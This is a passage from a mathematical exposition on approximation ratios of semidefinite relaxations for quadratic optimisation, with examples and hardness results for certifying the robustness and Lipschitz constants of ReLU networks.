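The true maximum is 2.618, where both constraints hold with equality. In the relaxation, let x₁ and x₂ be independent random numbers with mean zero and mean square t. For every t, both constraint functions average zero and the objective averages t, so the relaxed maximum is infinite.

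Adding a ball x₁² + x₂² ≤ R makes the relaxed maximum finite and restores the condition on the matrices. For R above 2.24, the ball contains the true optimum, so OPT remains 2.618. The relaxed value is (R + 3)/2, so at R = 100 it is 51.5 and the ratio is 19.7. The ratio grows linearly with R, although the problem always has three constraints. Therefore, no bound that depends only on the number of constraints can hold once two of them are indefinite.

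In another example from He and colleagues, the size of the coefficients determines the ratio:

maximise x₁² + x₂²/M subject to

Mx₁x₂ + x₂² ≤ 1, −Mx₁x₂ + x₂² ≤ 1, M(x₁² − x₂²) ≤ 1.

Let M = 100. The first two constraints together require 100·|x₁x₂| ≤ 1 − x₂², so x₁ and x₂ cannot both be large. The third requires x₁² ≤ x₂² + 0.01, so x₁ can be large only if x₂ is too. At the optimum, x₁² is 0.0161 and x₂² is 0.0061, which gives OPT = 0.0162.

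The relaxation allows x₁ = ±1.005 and x₂ = ±1 with independent random signs, so the product x₁x₂ averages zero. All three constraints hold with equality on average. The relaxed value is 1.01 + 0.01 = 1.02, about 63 times OPT. He et al. prove that the ratio is at least 0.38M for every M, and for large M it is close to 0.62M.

The draws also show where the proof for a single indefinite constraint fails for this problem. The first constraint function equals 101.5 when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and the second equals 101.5 when they have opposite signs. Each constraint holds in half of the draws, but no draw satisfies both.

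### A bound that uses the data

He and colleagues also prove a bound for any number of indefinite constraints, but it depends on the matrices and on the relaxed solution X. Suppose that d constraints are positive semidefinite and i are indefinite. For each indefinite constraint, compute the Frobenius norm of AₖX, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Let N be the largest of these norms and S the sum of their squares. Then

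SDP/OPT ≤ 1 + max{20 + 8 ln d, min{(20 + 8 ln i)·N, √(200·S)}}.

If there are no indefinite constraints, only the term with d remains, and the bound is again logarithmic. If all constraints are indefinite, the term with d drops out.

The norms enter because the proof draws a Gaussian vector with covariance X. The k-th constraint function then has variance at most twice the squared norm of AₖX. When this norm is large, the constraint holds on average only because large violations and large slack cancel. The objective is at least its average with probability above 3/100, and the proof sets the limit on the constraint functions high enough that all of them stay below it in some draw where this happens.

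Using the bound requires solving the relaxation, sorting the constraints by definiteness and computing one matrix product per indefinite constraint, but it does not require knowing OPT. For the example with M = 100, the squared norms are 5,051, 5,051 and 20,201, and the bound is 2,463. This is 39 times the actual ratio of 63, although both grow in proportion to M.

Random signs give a better bound in this case. As in the logarithmic theorem, the ratio is at most the largest constraint value in any draw, even for indefinite constraints. In the example, a single draw therefore proves the ratio is at most 101.5.

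Special structure can also make up for indefinite constraints. Derinkuyu and Pınar cite a result of Alexander Fradkov on matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. If the objective and constraint matrices all commute, one rotation of the coordinates makes them all diagonal, and every function becomes a weighted sum of squares. Setting each coordinate to the square root of its relaxed mean square then gives a feasible point with the value SDP, so the relaxation is exact no matter how many constraints are indefinite.

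*Improved Approximation Algorithms for Orthogonally Constrained Problems Using Semidefinite Optimization* (2025) proves a constant approximation ratio of 1/3 for another family of problems, in which the unknown is a matrix whose columns have length 1 and are pairwise orthogonal. Its rounding algorithm finds a solution with at least a third of the optimal value, even though the orthogonality conditions are indefinite quadratic equations. With ten columns, 45 of the 55 quadratic equations are orthogonality conditions.

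### Linear terms in the objective

A linear term in the objective weakens the bound only slightly if the ellipsoids still have a common centre at zero. If the objective is xᵀAx + 2bᵀx, we can multiply the linear term by a new variable t and add the constraint t² ≤ 1. For a fixed x, the new objective is linear in t, so its maximum is at t = 1 or t = −1, and replacing x by −x turns the second case into the first. The new problem therefore has the same optimum as the old one. It is homogeneous and has one more positive semidefinite constraint, so the logarithmic bound applies with m + 1 in place of m.

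Ben-Tal and colleagues use this step in robust optimisation, where a quadratic constraint must hold for every perturbation of its data in an intersection of centred ellipsoids. They replace this requirement with a matrix inequality that implies it. If the matrix inequality has no solution, some perturbation violates the constraint once the perturbation set is enlarged by a factor of at most √(2 ln(6s)), where s is the sum of the ranks of the ellipsoids' matrices. For 1,000 slabs, whose matrices each have rank one, this factor is 4.2. Derinkuyu and Pınar found an error in the proof and fixed it without changing the factor.

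### Ellipsoids with different centres

Linear terms in the constraints are more expensive. The problem is now

maximise xᵀAx + 2bᵀx subject to ‖Fₖx + gₖ‖² ≤ 1 for k = 1, …, m.

Zero must lie strictly inside every ellipsoid, so every vector gₖ is shorter than 1. Let g be the length of the longest. If the ellipsoids are all centred at zero, g = 0, and g approaches 1 as zero approaches the edge of one of them. The objective is zero at x = 0, so the ratio compares the gains over the value at that point.

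The number of constraints alone no longer bounds the ratio, even with one variable. Suppose we maximise x² subject to (x + 0.9)² ≤ 1 and (x − 0.9)² ≤ 1. Both constraints hold only when |x| ≤ 0.1, so OPT is 0.01. A random x with mean zero and mean square 0.19 satisfies both constraints on average, so the relaxation's value is 0.19 and the ratio is 19. Replacing 0.9 with a general g gives a ratio of (1 + g)/(1 − g), which grows without bound as g approaches 1. The relaxation is loose because of how the constraints describe the feasible set, since the single constraint (10x)² ≤ 1 describes the same interval and makes the relaxation exact.

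Paul Tseng, in *Further Results on Approximating Nonconvex Quadratic Optimization by Semidefinite Programming Relaxation* (2001), bounds the ratio by

((√m + g)/(1 − g))².

For a common centre this is m, which is below the original logarithmic bound for up to 11 constraints. *An Improved Analysis of Semidefinite Approximation Bound for Nonconvex Nonhomogeneous Quadratic Optimization* (Hsia, Wang and Xu, 2014) replaces m in this formula with r, which is the smaller of n + 1 and (√(8m + 17) − 3)/2 rounded up. For large m, r is about √(2m), so the bound grows with the square root of m instead of m. Both results assume that the relaxation has an optimal solution.

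Hsia and colleagues start from a relaxed solution of rank at most r. They split it into at most r rank-one matrices, each with an objective value of at least the relaxed value times the matrix's diagonal entry for the constant 1. These entries add up to 1, so at least one is 1/r or more. Dividing that matrix by its entry gives a point x for which no ‖Fₖx + gₖ‖ exceeds √r. If the objective's linear term is negative at x, they use −x instead. They then multiply the point by (1 − g)/(√r + g) to make it feasible, and the objective value is at least the square of this factor times its value before scaling.

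The paper applies the bound to the assignment polytope, the set of n × n tables of nonnegative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Taking the table with all entries equal to 1/n as the zero point gives g = 1 − 2/n. For n = 10, there are 100 constraints and the ratio is at most 485.

Yinyu Ye had already proved a bound that is logarithmic in m, but only for objectives with a positive semidefinite matrix A and no linear term. As corrected by Hsia and colleagues, it is

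4 ln(4m(n + 1)p)/(1 − g)²,

where p is the largest rank of the matrices FₖᵀFₖ.

A later paper, *Improved semidefinite approximation bounds for nonconvex nonhomogeneous quadratic optimization* (2015), uses a randomised algorithm to obtain a bound for general objectives that is sharp in the order of the number of ellipsoids. Random signs provide a short proof of a logarithmic bound. Replace the constant 1 in the relaxation by a variable t with mean square 1, so that the constraint functions become the positive semidefinite forms ‖Fₖx + tgₖ‖². Every draw (x, t) then satisfies

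xᵀAx + 2t·bᵀx = SDP.

The variable t is a sum of random signs with coefficients whose squares add up to 1. Ben-Tal and colleagues prove that such a sum lies between −1 and 1 with probability at least 1/3. The probability that at least one constraint function exceeds L = 3 ln(3√3·m) is less than 1/3, by the tail bound from the logarithmic theorem. So in some draw, |t| ≤ 1 and every constraint function is at most L.

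For this draw, choose the sign of x so that bᵀx is nonnegative. Because |t| ≤ 1, the objective at x is at least SDP. The triangle inequality gives ‖Fₖx‖ ≤ √L + g, so multiplying x by (1 − g)/(√L + g) makes it feasible. The quadratic term shrinks by the square of this factor and the nonnegative linear term by less, so

SDP ≤ ((√L + g)/(1 − g))²·OPT.

For 1,000 constraints and at least 43 variables, the three general bounds are as follows.

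| Bound | g = 0 | g = 0.5 | g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tseng, with m | 1,000 | 4,127 | 105,773 |
| Hsia and colleagues, with r = 44 | 44 | 204 | 5,675 |
| Random signs, with L = 25.7 | 25.7 | 124 | 3,560 |

The bound from random signs is the smallest of the three when there are at least 252 constraints and enough variables that n + 1 does not limit r. For a fixed g, it grows like log m, but the factor 1/(1 − g)² can be far larger than log m.

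The point from which the objective is measured also matters when all the constraints have the same centre. *On the Ω(n) SDP relaxation gap for Submodular Box-Constrained Quadratic Programming* (2026) finds a relaxation gap for quadratic objectives over a box that grows at least in proportion to the number of variables n. A quadratic function is submodular if no product of two different variables has a positive coefficient. The relaxation is exact for minimising such a function without linear terms over a box centred at zero, because replacing each variable by the square root of its relaxed mean square cannot raise the objective. With linear terms, the logarithmic bound still limits the gain over the value at the centre of the box, but a ratio measured from another point can be much larger.

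### Minimisation with reversed constraints

Luo, Sidiropoulos and colleagues (2006), in *Approximation Bounds for Quadratic Optimization with Homogeneous Quadratic Constraints*, look for the shortest vector that satisfies a set of lower limits:

minimise ‖x‖² subject to xᵀAₖx ≥ 1 for k = 0, …, m.

All matrices are positive semidefinite, as in the logarithmic theorem, but each constraint now excludes the inside of an ellipsoid. Luo and colleagues prove that the ratio, here OPT/SDP, is at most

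27(m + 1)²/π.

For m = 1,000, this is about 8.6 million.

The square arises because a random draw must now be scaled up until its smallest constraint value reaches 1, and small values of a Gaussian quadratic form, unlike large ones, are not exponentially rare. If Aₖ has rank one and the constraint function has mean 1, the function is the square of a standard Gaussian variable, which falls below a small δ with probability about 0.8√δ. For m such probabilities to add up to less than 1, δ must be of order 1/m², so the scaling multiplies the objective by a factor of order m².

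For complex vectors, the constraint function is the sum of two independent squares. The probability that it falls below δ is proportional to δ instead of √δ, so a δ of order 1/m is enough. The bound is then 8(m + 1), or 8,008 for m = 1,000.

The square of m is necessary for real vectors, even in two dimensions. Take m unit vectors aₖ, evenly spaced over a half circle, and require (aₖ·x)² ≥ 1 for each. Two independent coordinates with mean square 1 satisfy every constraint on average, and the relaxed value is 2. A true solution x must stay away from the directions perpendicular to the vectors aₖ. These directions are so close together that x always lies within an angle of π/(2m) of one of them. The length of x must therefore be at least 1/sin(π/(2m)), and the ratio is

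1/(2 sin²(π/(2m))) ≈ 0.2m².

With 1,000 constraints, the ratio is about 203,000. The bound of Luo and colleagues is some 42 times larger but has the right order.

One indefinite constraint again changes only the constant. If A₀ is indefinite and the objective is any positive semidefinite form, He and colleagues bound the ratio by 10⁶m²/π, which is about 3.2 × 10¹¹ for m = 1,000. The constant is large because the proof guarantees only a 3% chance that the indefinite constraint reaches its average.

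Two indefinite constraints remove the bound here as well. He and colleagues attribute an example of this to Luo and colleagues:

minimise x₁² + x₂² subject to x₂² ≥ 1, x₁² + Mx₁x₂ ≥ 1, x₁² − Mx₁x₂ ≥ 1.

Two independent coordinates with mean square 1 satisfy all constraints on average, so the relaxed minimum is 2. In the original problem, the last two constraints require x₁² ≥ 1 + M·|x₁x₂|, and |x₂| is at least 1. If M = 100, |x₁| must therefore be at least 100.01. This makes the true minimum 10,003 and the ratio about 5,000.

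With more indefinite constraints, the ratio can be infinite. In the earlier four-constraint problem of minimising x₄², for example, the true minimum is 3 and the relaxed minimum is 0.

### The bounds side by side

In the rows with one indefinite constraint, m is the number of other constraints. The bound for different centres comes from random signs, with L = 3 ln(3√3·m).

| Change to the premises | Bound on the ratio | Value for m = 1,000 | Sharp? |
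|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 ln m + 2√(ln m) + 1 | 20.1 | Yes, including the coefficient 2 |
| Linear terms in the objective | The same with m + 1 | 20.1 | Yes, including the coefficient 2 |
| One indefinite constraint | 2 ln(174mμ) | 24.1 to 37.9 | In the order ln m |
| Two or more indefinite constraints | None from m alone; a formula with the norms of AₖX | Depends on the data | The formula has the right order in M in the example |
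| Different centres | ((√L + g)/(1 − g))² | 124 for g = 0.5 | In the order ln m for fixed g; growth of at least 1/(1 − g) is unavoidable |
| Minimising ‖x‖² with constraints xᵀAₖx ≥ 1 | 27(m + 1)²/π | 8.6 million | Up to a constant factor |
| Minimisation, one indefinite constraint | 10⁶m²/π | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | In the order m² |
| Minimisation, two or more indefinite constraints | None | None | The ratio can be infinite |

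## Why the theorems do not cover ReLU constraints

Each ReLU neuron z = max(0, y) adds three constraints to the certification problem:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z(z − y) = 0.

These constraints break several premises of the logarithmic theorem at once, and none of the bounds for a single dropped premise covers the combination.

### The premises one at a time

The theorem requires positive semidefinite constraint matrices, but the matrix of the ReLU equation z(z − y) = 0 is indefinite. The equation also counts as two inequalities, z(z − y) ≤ 0 and z(z − y) ≥ 0. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, keeps only the first because the second follows from z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y. Even then, a network with 1,000 neurons has 1,000 indefinite constraints, while the bounds that depend only on the number of constraints allow at most one.

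The constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y are linear, and a bias b adds the linear term −bz to the equation. Multiplying every linear term by a new variable t with t² = 1 would make the problem homogeneous. But z ≥ 0 would then become tz ≥ 0, which has an indefinite matrix, and the same would happen to z ≥ y, so each neuron would have three indefinite constraints instead of one. The bounds for ellipsoids with different centres allow linear terms, but they require convex constraints and a point that satisfies all of them strictly, which is impossible for an equation.

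The ReLU equation's right-hand side causes a separate problem because it is 0, while the shrinking step in the theorem's proof relies on every constraint having a right-hand side of 1. Suppose a neuron has no bias and z(z − y) equals 0.3 in some draw. Dividing the vector by 10 lowers this value to 0.003, but scaling can't bring it to 0 without shrinking the whole vector to zero.

The repair from the first section, which moves the input into the input set and runs the network forward, always gives a feasible point. However, the relaxed value is an average over the activations in the random vector, and the forward run discards them. Proving a ratio would require showing that the objective at the recomputed activations is at least a fixed positive fraction of the relaxed value, but the examples below show that this fraction may be zero.

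### One neuron

A single neuron is enough for an arbitrarily large ratio. Let x range over [−l, 1] and maximise z = max(0, x), so the true maximum is 1. In the relaxation, the condition E[z²] = E[zx] means that z − x/2 has the same mean square as x/2. The average of z − x/2 is therefore at most half the root mean square of x:

E[z] ≤ (E[x] + √E[x²])/2.

The box constraint gives E[x²] ≤ l − (l − 1)E[x]. Choosing the best value of E[x] leads to a relaxed maximum of

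(l + 1)²/(8(l − 1)) for l ≥ 3.

The ratio is 25/24 for l = 4, the single neuron from the first section, and 12.9 for l = 100. Both cases have four constraints, so the number of constraints cannot bound the ratio.

The optional activation-range constraint removes this gap. Since z lies between 0 and 1, we can add z² ≤ z. In the relaxation this implies E[z]² ≤ E[z²] ≤ E[z], so the average of z is at most 1. With two neurons, activation-range constraints are no longer enough to remove the gap.

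### Two neurons with the same input

Let x range over [−1, 1], let z₁ and z₂ both equal max(0, x), and maximise z₁ − z₂. Since z₁ = z₂, the true maximum is 0. The relaxation allows the following random vector, which takes each of two values with probability 1/2.

| | x | z₁ | z₂ | z₁(z₁ − x) | z₂(z₂ − x) | z₂ − x | z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
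| Second outcome | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first neuron is correct in both outcomes. The second satisfies its ReLU equation in both, but in the first outcome it violates z₂ ≥ x. This constraint is linear, so the relaxation requires it only for the means, and both means are zero. The relaxed value is therefore at least 1/2. It is exactly 1/2 because of the identity

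1/2 − (z₁ − z₂) = (z₁ − x/2 − 1/2)² − z₁(z₁ − x) + (1 − x²)/4 + z₂/2 + (z₂ − x)/2.

On the right-hand side, the square is never negative, the second term averages to zero, and the constraints make the averages of the other three terms nonnegative.

Activation ranges do not help here, since z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 1 in both outcomes. The older triangle relaxation also gives 1/2, so the semidefinite relaxation has no advantage over it in this example. Rounding fails completely, because running the network forward on any input we draw makes the two activations equal and the objective 0.

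If the output layer has a small positive bias δ, the objective is z₁ − z₂ + δ. The true maximum is then δ and the relaxed value δ + 1/2, so the ratio is

(δ + 1/2)/δ.

For δ = 0.01 the ratio is 51, although the problem has only seven constraints. This ratio depends on a constant in the objective, but changing the weights has a similar effect. Suppose the second neuron computes max(0, 0.9x) instead. The true maximum of z₁ − z₂ is now 0.1, and the relaxed value is still 1/2 because the same random vector remains feasible, so the ratio is 5 without any constant. A weight of 0.99 raises it to 50.

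The additive gap grows with the size of the network. If k inputs between −1 and 1 each feed their own pair of identical neurons, and the objective is the sum of the k differences within pairs, the true maximum is still 0 but the relaxed value is k/2. The minimum is also 0, so the range-relative gap is infinite as well. A classifier with a constant margin of 10 could contain 500 such pairs, because their differences are always 0 in the actual network. It would be safe for every input in the box, but the relaxation would give a lower bound of 10 − 250 = −240 on its margin. If the input set is the unit ball instead of the box, the gap is √k/2, or 11.2 for 500 pairs, and the lower bound is −1.2.

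### The data-dependent bound

He et al. allow any number of indefinite constraints, but their bound grows with the norms of the matrices AₖX. It also assumes that every constraint has the form xᵀAₖx ≤ 1. One could try allowing each ReLU equation a small tolerance η, so that |z(z − y)| ≤ η. Dividing by η makes the right-hand side 1 but multiplies the norm of AₖX by 1/η. As η approaches 0, which corresponds to the exact equation, the bound grows without limit unless AₖX = 0. For a ReLU neuron without a bias, AₖX = 0 would mean that y and z are zero in every draw.

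For the pair of identical neurons, the actual ratio also diverges as η → 0. With the tolerance η, the true maximum of z₁ − z₂ is √η, attained at x = 0, z₁ = √η, z₂ = 0, while the relaxed value is √(1/4 + η).

| Tolerance η | True maximum | Relaxed value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.510 | 5.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.500 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | infinite |

As η shrinks, the data-dependent bound grows like 1/η and the true ratio grows like 1/(2√η), so a sharper formula of the same kind could grow more slowly than 1/η, but not more slowly than the true ratio. The bound also does not cover the linear constraints, which cause the gap in this example.

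### Multiplying constraints

Products of the linear constraints close the gap between the two identical neurons. The quantities z₁, z₂, z₁ − x and z₂ − x are never negative in a true run of the network, so the constraints

z₁(z₂ − x) ≥ 0 and z₂(z₁ − x) ≥ 0

are redundant in the original problem. In the relaxation they are not. The first gives E[z₁z₂] ≥ E[z₁x], and the ReLU equation turns the right-hand side into E[z₁²]. The second gives E[z₁z₂] ≥ E[z₂²] in the same way. Adding the two yields

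E[(z₁ − z₂)²] = E[z₁²] + E[z₂²] − 2E[z₁z₂] ≤ 0,

so z₁ and z₂ are equal in every draw and the relaxed value is 0. If the second neuron has the weight 0.9, the corresponding products force z₂ = 0.9z₁, and the relaxed value falls to the true maximum of 0.1.

The pairwise slope constraint of Fazlyab and colleagues also removes the whole gap for identical neurons, where it reduces to (z₁ − z₂)² ≤ 0.

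Each pair of neurons has four products: z₁z₂, the two products above, and (z₁ − y₁)(z₂ − y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the values that enter the neurons. For 1,000 neurons this makes about 2 million additional constraints. They still do not make the relaxation exact in general. In the example of Raghunathan and colleagues, where the neurons receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2ε and the relaxed value 2.41ε. Let s and g be independent random signs and set

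x₁ = ε, x₂ = sε, z₁ = ε(9/8 + 3s/4 + √3·g/8), z₂ = ε(9/8 − 3s/4 + √3·g/8).

This random vector satisfies the original constraints and all four products on average, and its objective value is 2.25ε. The four products therefore remove at most about 40% of the gap.

*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses a larger family of such inequalities for a related problem, bounding how fast a network's output can change near a given input. The inequalities come from copositive matrices, whose quadratic forms are nonnegative on all vectors without negative entries. Since z and z − y are never negative, every copositive matrix gives a valid inequality for them. After the computation, a test based on the dual problem can confirm that the bound is exact. But the semidefinite programs become intractable for practical networks with hundreds of neurons, so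 the method first replaces the network with a smaller one that behaves identically near the input.

The ratio theorems still do not apply when products are added, because the new constraints are also indefinite and have zero on the right-hand side.

### When the relaxation is exact

The relaxation is exact for some networks with one hidden layer. Zhang proves this for a modified attack problem. The ordinary problem asks for the smallest change to an input x̂ that changes the prediction. The modified problem prescribes a target ẑ for the activations f(x) of the last hidden layer:

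minimise ‖x − x̂‖ subject to ‖f(x) − ẑ‖ ≤ ρ.

The ordinary problem is the limiting case of an infinitely large radius ρ, since a ball of infinite radius is a half-space.

The proof represents random variables as vectors, with the inner product of two vectors equal to the expected product of the variables. A unit vector e represents the constant 1. For a fixed vector x, the constraint E[z²] ≤ E[zx] confines z to a ball with centre x/2 and radius ‖x‖/2, and the linear constraints leave only a cap of this ball. The vectors x whose cap comes within ρ of the target ẑe form a region bounded by a hyperboloid. The solution of the relaxation is the point of this region closest to x̂e. The relaxation is exact if this point lies on the axis through e, because the point then describes an ordinary input, and loose if it lies on the side of the hyperboloid.

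For one neuron with the target 1, Zhang shows that the relaxation is loose exactly when x̂ ≤ 0 and

1/(1 + |x̂|) ≤ ρ < 1.

For example, if x̂ = −1 and ρ = 0.8, the nearest successful input is 0.2, at a distance of 1.2, while the relaxed distance is 1.04.

For a whole layer with weight matrix W, the relaxation is exact in the trivial case where x̂ itself already meets the target. It is also exact if

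ρ < ẑ_min/(2(1 + κ)) and no entry of Wx̂ − ẑ reaches ẑ_min²/(2ρκ) in absolute value,

where ẑ_min is the smallest entry of the target and κ = ‖W‖²·‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖_∞. The number κ is at least 1 and increases as the neurons' weight vectors approach linear dependence. Two perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 have κ = 1. If the angle between them is only 8°, κ is about 200, and ρ must be less than about 1/400 of ẑ_min. Two identical neurons are excluded because WWᵀ then has no inverse.

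The condition also limits which attacks the theorem covers. Since κ ≥ 1, ρ is less than a quarter of ẑ_min, so every neuron is active at every input that meets the target. The network is linear on these inputs, which makes the original problem equivalent to a convex one. The two-neuron example, by contrast, depends on inputs on both sides of the kink.

In experiments, Zhang found exact relaxations well beyond these conditions. He trained networks on MNIST digits and used the activations of one image as the target for the next. He tested 1,000 instances per setting and counted a relaxation as exact if the largest eigenvalue of the solution was more than 1,000 times the second largest. For a convolutional network, the success rate reached 100% with one layer and was 0% with two or more. The first layer has more neurons than inputs, so WWᵀ has no inverse and the theorem does not explain the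 one-layer result. Zhang describes the relaxation as often loose in practice for the ordinary attack problem, which is closer to certification.

He explains the effect of depth with a network that applies ReLU twice to a single number. The second application changes nothing, so the true problem is the same as with one layer. But in the relaxation, the first activation only has to lie in the region bounded by the hyperboloid instead of in a ball around the target, and that region contains additional points away from the axis.

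Azuma and colleagues study the certification problem itself, for one hidden layer and without pairwise constraints. For a single neuron, they prove that the relaxation is exact if y ≥ 0 at the midpoint of the input interval. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The intervals [−4, 1] and [−2, 1] both have negative midpoints, and the relaxation has a gap on [−4, 1] but gives the exact maximum over [−2, 1]. For a box, their theorem requires the weight matrix to be the identity, so each neuron has its own input and the problem separates into single neurons. SDP-CROWN's exactness result for a ball centred at zero also assumes that each neuron acts on its own input. In the two-neuron example, the neurons share an input, so neither result applies.

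For a ball, however, Azuma and colleagues claim that the relaxation is exact for every weight matrix, and the two-neuron example contradicts this claim. In one dimension a ball is an interval, so |x| ≤ 1 is a valid input set, and the relaxed value is 1/2 instead of 0. In their proof, they replace the activations in an optimal relaxed solution with their averages and argue that some input still matches them, but they treat coefficients that depend on the activations as constants. In the example, the averages are z₁ = 1/2 and z₂ = 0. The first requires x = 1/2 and the second x ≤ 0, so no input matches both. Adding the pairwise slope constraint closes the gap in this example but does not repair the proof for general weight matrices.

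### What complexity theory rules out

The examples show that the basic relaxation has no ratio bound that depends only on the size of the network. A relaxation with more constraints might have one, but hardness results for ReLU networks make this very unlikely.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, consider the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction, measured by the sum of the absolute changes to the input entries (the ℓ₁ norm). Let r₀ be the size of this perturbation and r a radius that a method certifies as safe. The approximation ratio is r₀/r. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of

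(1 − o(1)) ln n

for networks with n neurons, where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as n grows. In particular, no efficient method can guarantee a constant share of the true radius for all networks. The proof uses a reduction from the set-cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element.

Weng and colleagues prove a stronger result under a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which states that 3SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, cannot be solved in less than exponential time in the worst case. They show that, for some constant c between 0 and 1, no algorithm running in time 2 to the power o(nᶜ) can guarantee the ratio above. On small networks, however, their own fast methods came within a factor of two to three of the exact radius, so the worst case need not be typical.

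For Lipschitz constants, the known limit is much higher than a logarithm. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, assume the exponential time hypothesis and prove that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the local Lipschitz constant with a ratio of order

d^(1 − c) for any constant c > 0,

where d is the length of the network's description. The theorem covers the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ versions of the constant. Its limit is almost proportional to the size of the network, and it comes from the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between them.

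The result closest to the certification problem is more recent. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that it is NP-hard to approximate the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor, even with one hidden layer. The reason such a strong statement is possible is that deciding whether a network has a positive output anywhere is already NP-hard. Suppose the true maximum is either zero or positive, and a method returns an upper bound U with

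OPT ≤ U ≤ α·OPT.

Then U is zero if OPT is zero and positive if OPT is positive, however large α is. A method with any finite ratio would therefore decide whether OPT is zero. The relaxation of the two identical neurons has no finite ratio, because it returns 1/2 when the maximum is zero.

The problem remains hard even when the input dimension is small. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons divides the input space into at most about nᵈ regions and is linear in each. Enumerating the regions solves the problem in roughly nᵈ time. Froese and colleagues prove that, under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm can do much better. With k hidden layers, the exponent is kd.

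These results limit every efficiently computable upper bound, whatever constraints it includes. If a polynomial-size semidefinite relaxation had a guaranteed ratio for the maximum of every network with one hidden layer, computing it would approximate the maximum within that ratio, and P would equal NP. This rules out a ratio of π/2, or even one that grows like ln m or m². A theorem with a guaranteed ratio must therefore restrict the networks or bound a different quantity.

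The Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer remains a candidate for an approximation guarantee. Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing it exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks of this depth. But the results showing that it is hard to approximate, including those of Froese and colleagues, apply only to networks with at least two hidden layers.

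## One hidden layer: Lipschitz bounds with a guaranteed ratio

A network with one hidden layer and a single output computes f(x) = vᵀσ(Wx + b). The rows w₁, …, wₘ of W are the weight vectors of the m neurons, v contains the output weights, and σ is the activation function. If f is the margin between two classes of a classifier, dividing its value at an input by a Lipschitz constant of f gives a certified radius. The smallest Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute, but a semidefinite program bounds a closely related quantity to within a constant factor.

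### From slopes to signs

Suppose the slope of σ always lies between 0 and 1, as it does for ReLU. Moving the input from x to x + h then changes the activation of neuron i by sᵢ(wᵢ·h) for some number sᵢ in [0, 1]. The output changes by

f(x + h) − f(x) = (s₁v₁w₁ + … + sₘvₘwₘ)·h.

Let A be the matrix with columns aᵢ = vᵢwᵢ, so that the bracket is As. If we measure h by its Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm), the output changes by at most ‖As‖₂ times this length. If we measure h by its largest absolute entry (the ℓ∞ norm), we need ‖As‖₁ instead, the sum of the absolute entries of As. In both cases, the best Lipschitz constant is at most

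F = max ‖As‖ over all s in [0, 1]ᵐ.

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, call F the formal global Lipschitz constant. Since a norm is convex, the maximum occurs where every slope is 0 or 1, and these values specify which neurons are active.

To turn slopes into signs, set sᵢ = (t₀ + tᵢ)/2, where t₀ and all tᵢ are 1 or −1. For t₀ = 1 this gives every slope pattern. For t₀ = −1 it gives the same patterns with a minus sign, which leaves the norm unchanged. In the ℓ2 case,

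F² = max ¼‖(t₀ + t₁)a₁ + … + (t₀ + tₘ)aₘ‖².

This is a squared length, so it is a positive semidefinite form in m + 1 signs, and by Nesterov's theorem the relaxation overestimates F² by a factor of at most π/2. It therefore overestimates F by a factor of at most √(π/2), or about 1.253.

In the ℓ∞ case, the sum of absolute entries is itself a maximum over a vector y of signs:

F = max ½[(t₀ + t₁)(y·a₁) + … + (t₀ + tₘ)(y·aₘ)].

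Every term multiplies an entry of y by one of the signs t₀, …, tₘ. The form is bilinear, so the ratio is at most Grothendieck's constant K_G. There is no square root this time because the form equals F instead of F². Wang and colleagues use the bound K_G < 1.783. Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*, have since narrowed the range to

1.773 ≤ K_G ≤ 1.7799.

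They used AI tools to search for the bounds and to certify them, and the certificates consist of thousands of numerical inequalities.

Neither factor depends on the weights or the number of neurons, so the certified radius is always at least 79.8% (in the ℓ2 norm) or 56.1% (in the ℓ∞ norm) of the radius that F itself would certify.

According to Wang and colleagues, constant ratios exist for ℓp perturbations with p ≥ 2, but for p < 2 the problem can be hard to approximate within almost polynomial factors. The case p = 1 is an exception because F is then the largest absolute entry of As, and one can maximize each entry's absolute value by switching on only the neurons that contribute with the same sign.

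### A network with two neurons

Consider

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

with perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm. Here a₁ = (1, 1) and a₂ = (1, −1), so As = (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂). The sum of the absolute entries is 2·max(s₁, s₂), and F = 2. The function attains this slope when x₁ increases from 0 to 1 while x₂ stays at 0, so 2 is also the true Lipschitz constant.

The sign problem is to maximise

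y₁t₀ + ½[y₁(t₁ + t₂) + y₂(t₁ − t₂)].

In the relaxation, the variables are random numbers with mean square 1, and the objective is an average. The first term is at most 1. The average of y₁(t₁ + t₂) is at most the root mean square of t₁ + t₂, and the same applies to y₂ and t₁ − t₂. The mean squares of t₁ + t₂ and t₁ − t₂ sum to 4, so their square roots sum to at most 2√2. The relaxed value is therefore at most 1 + √2.

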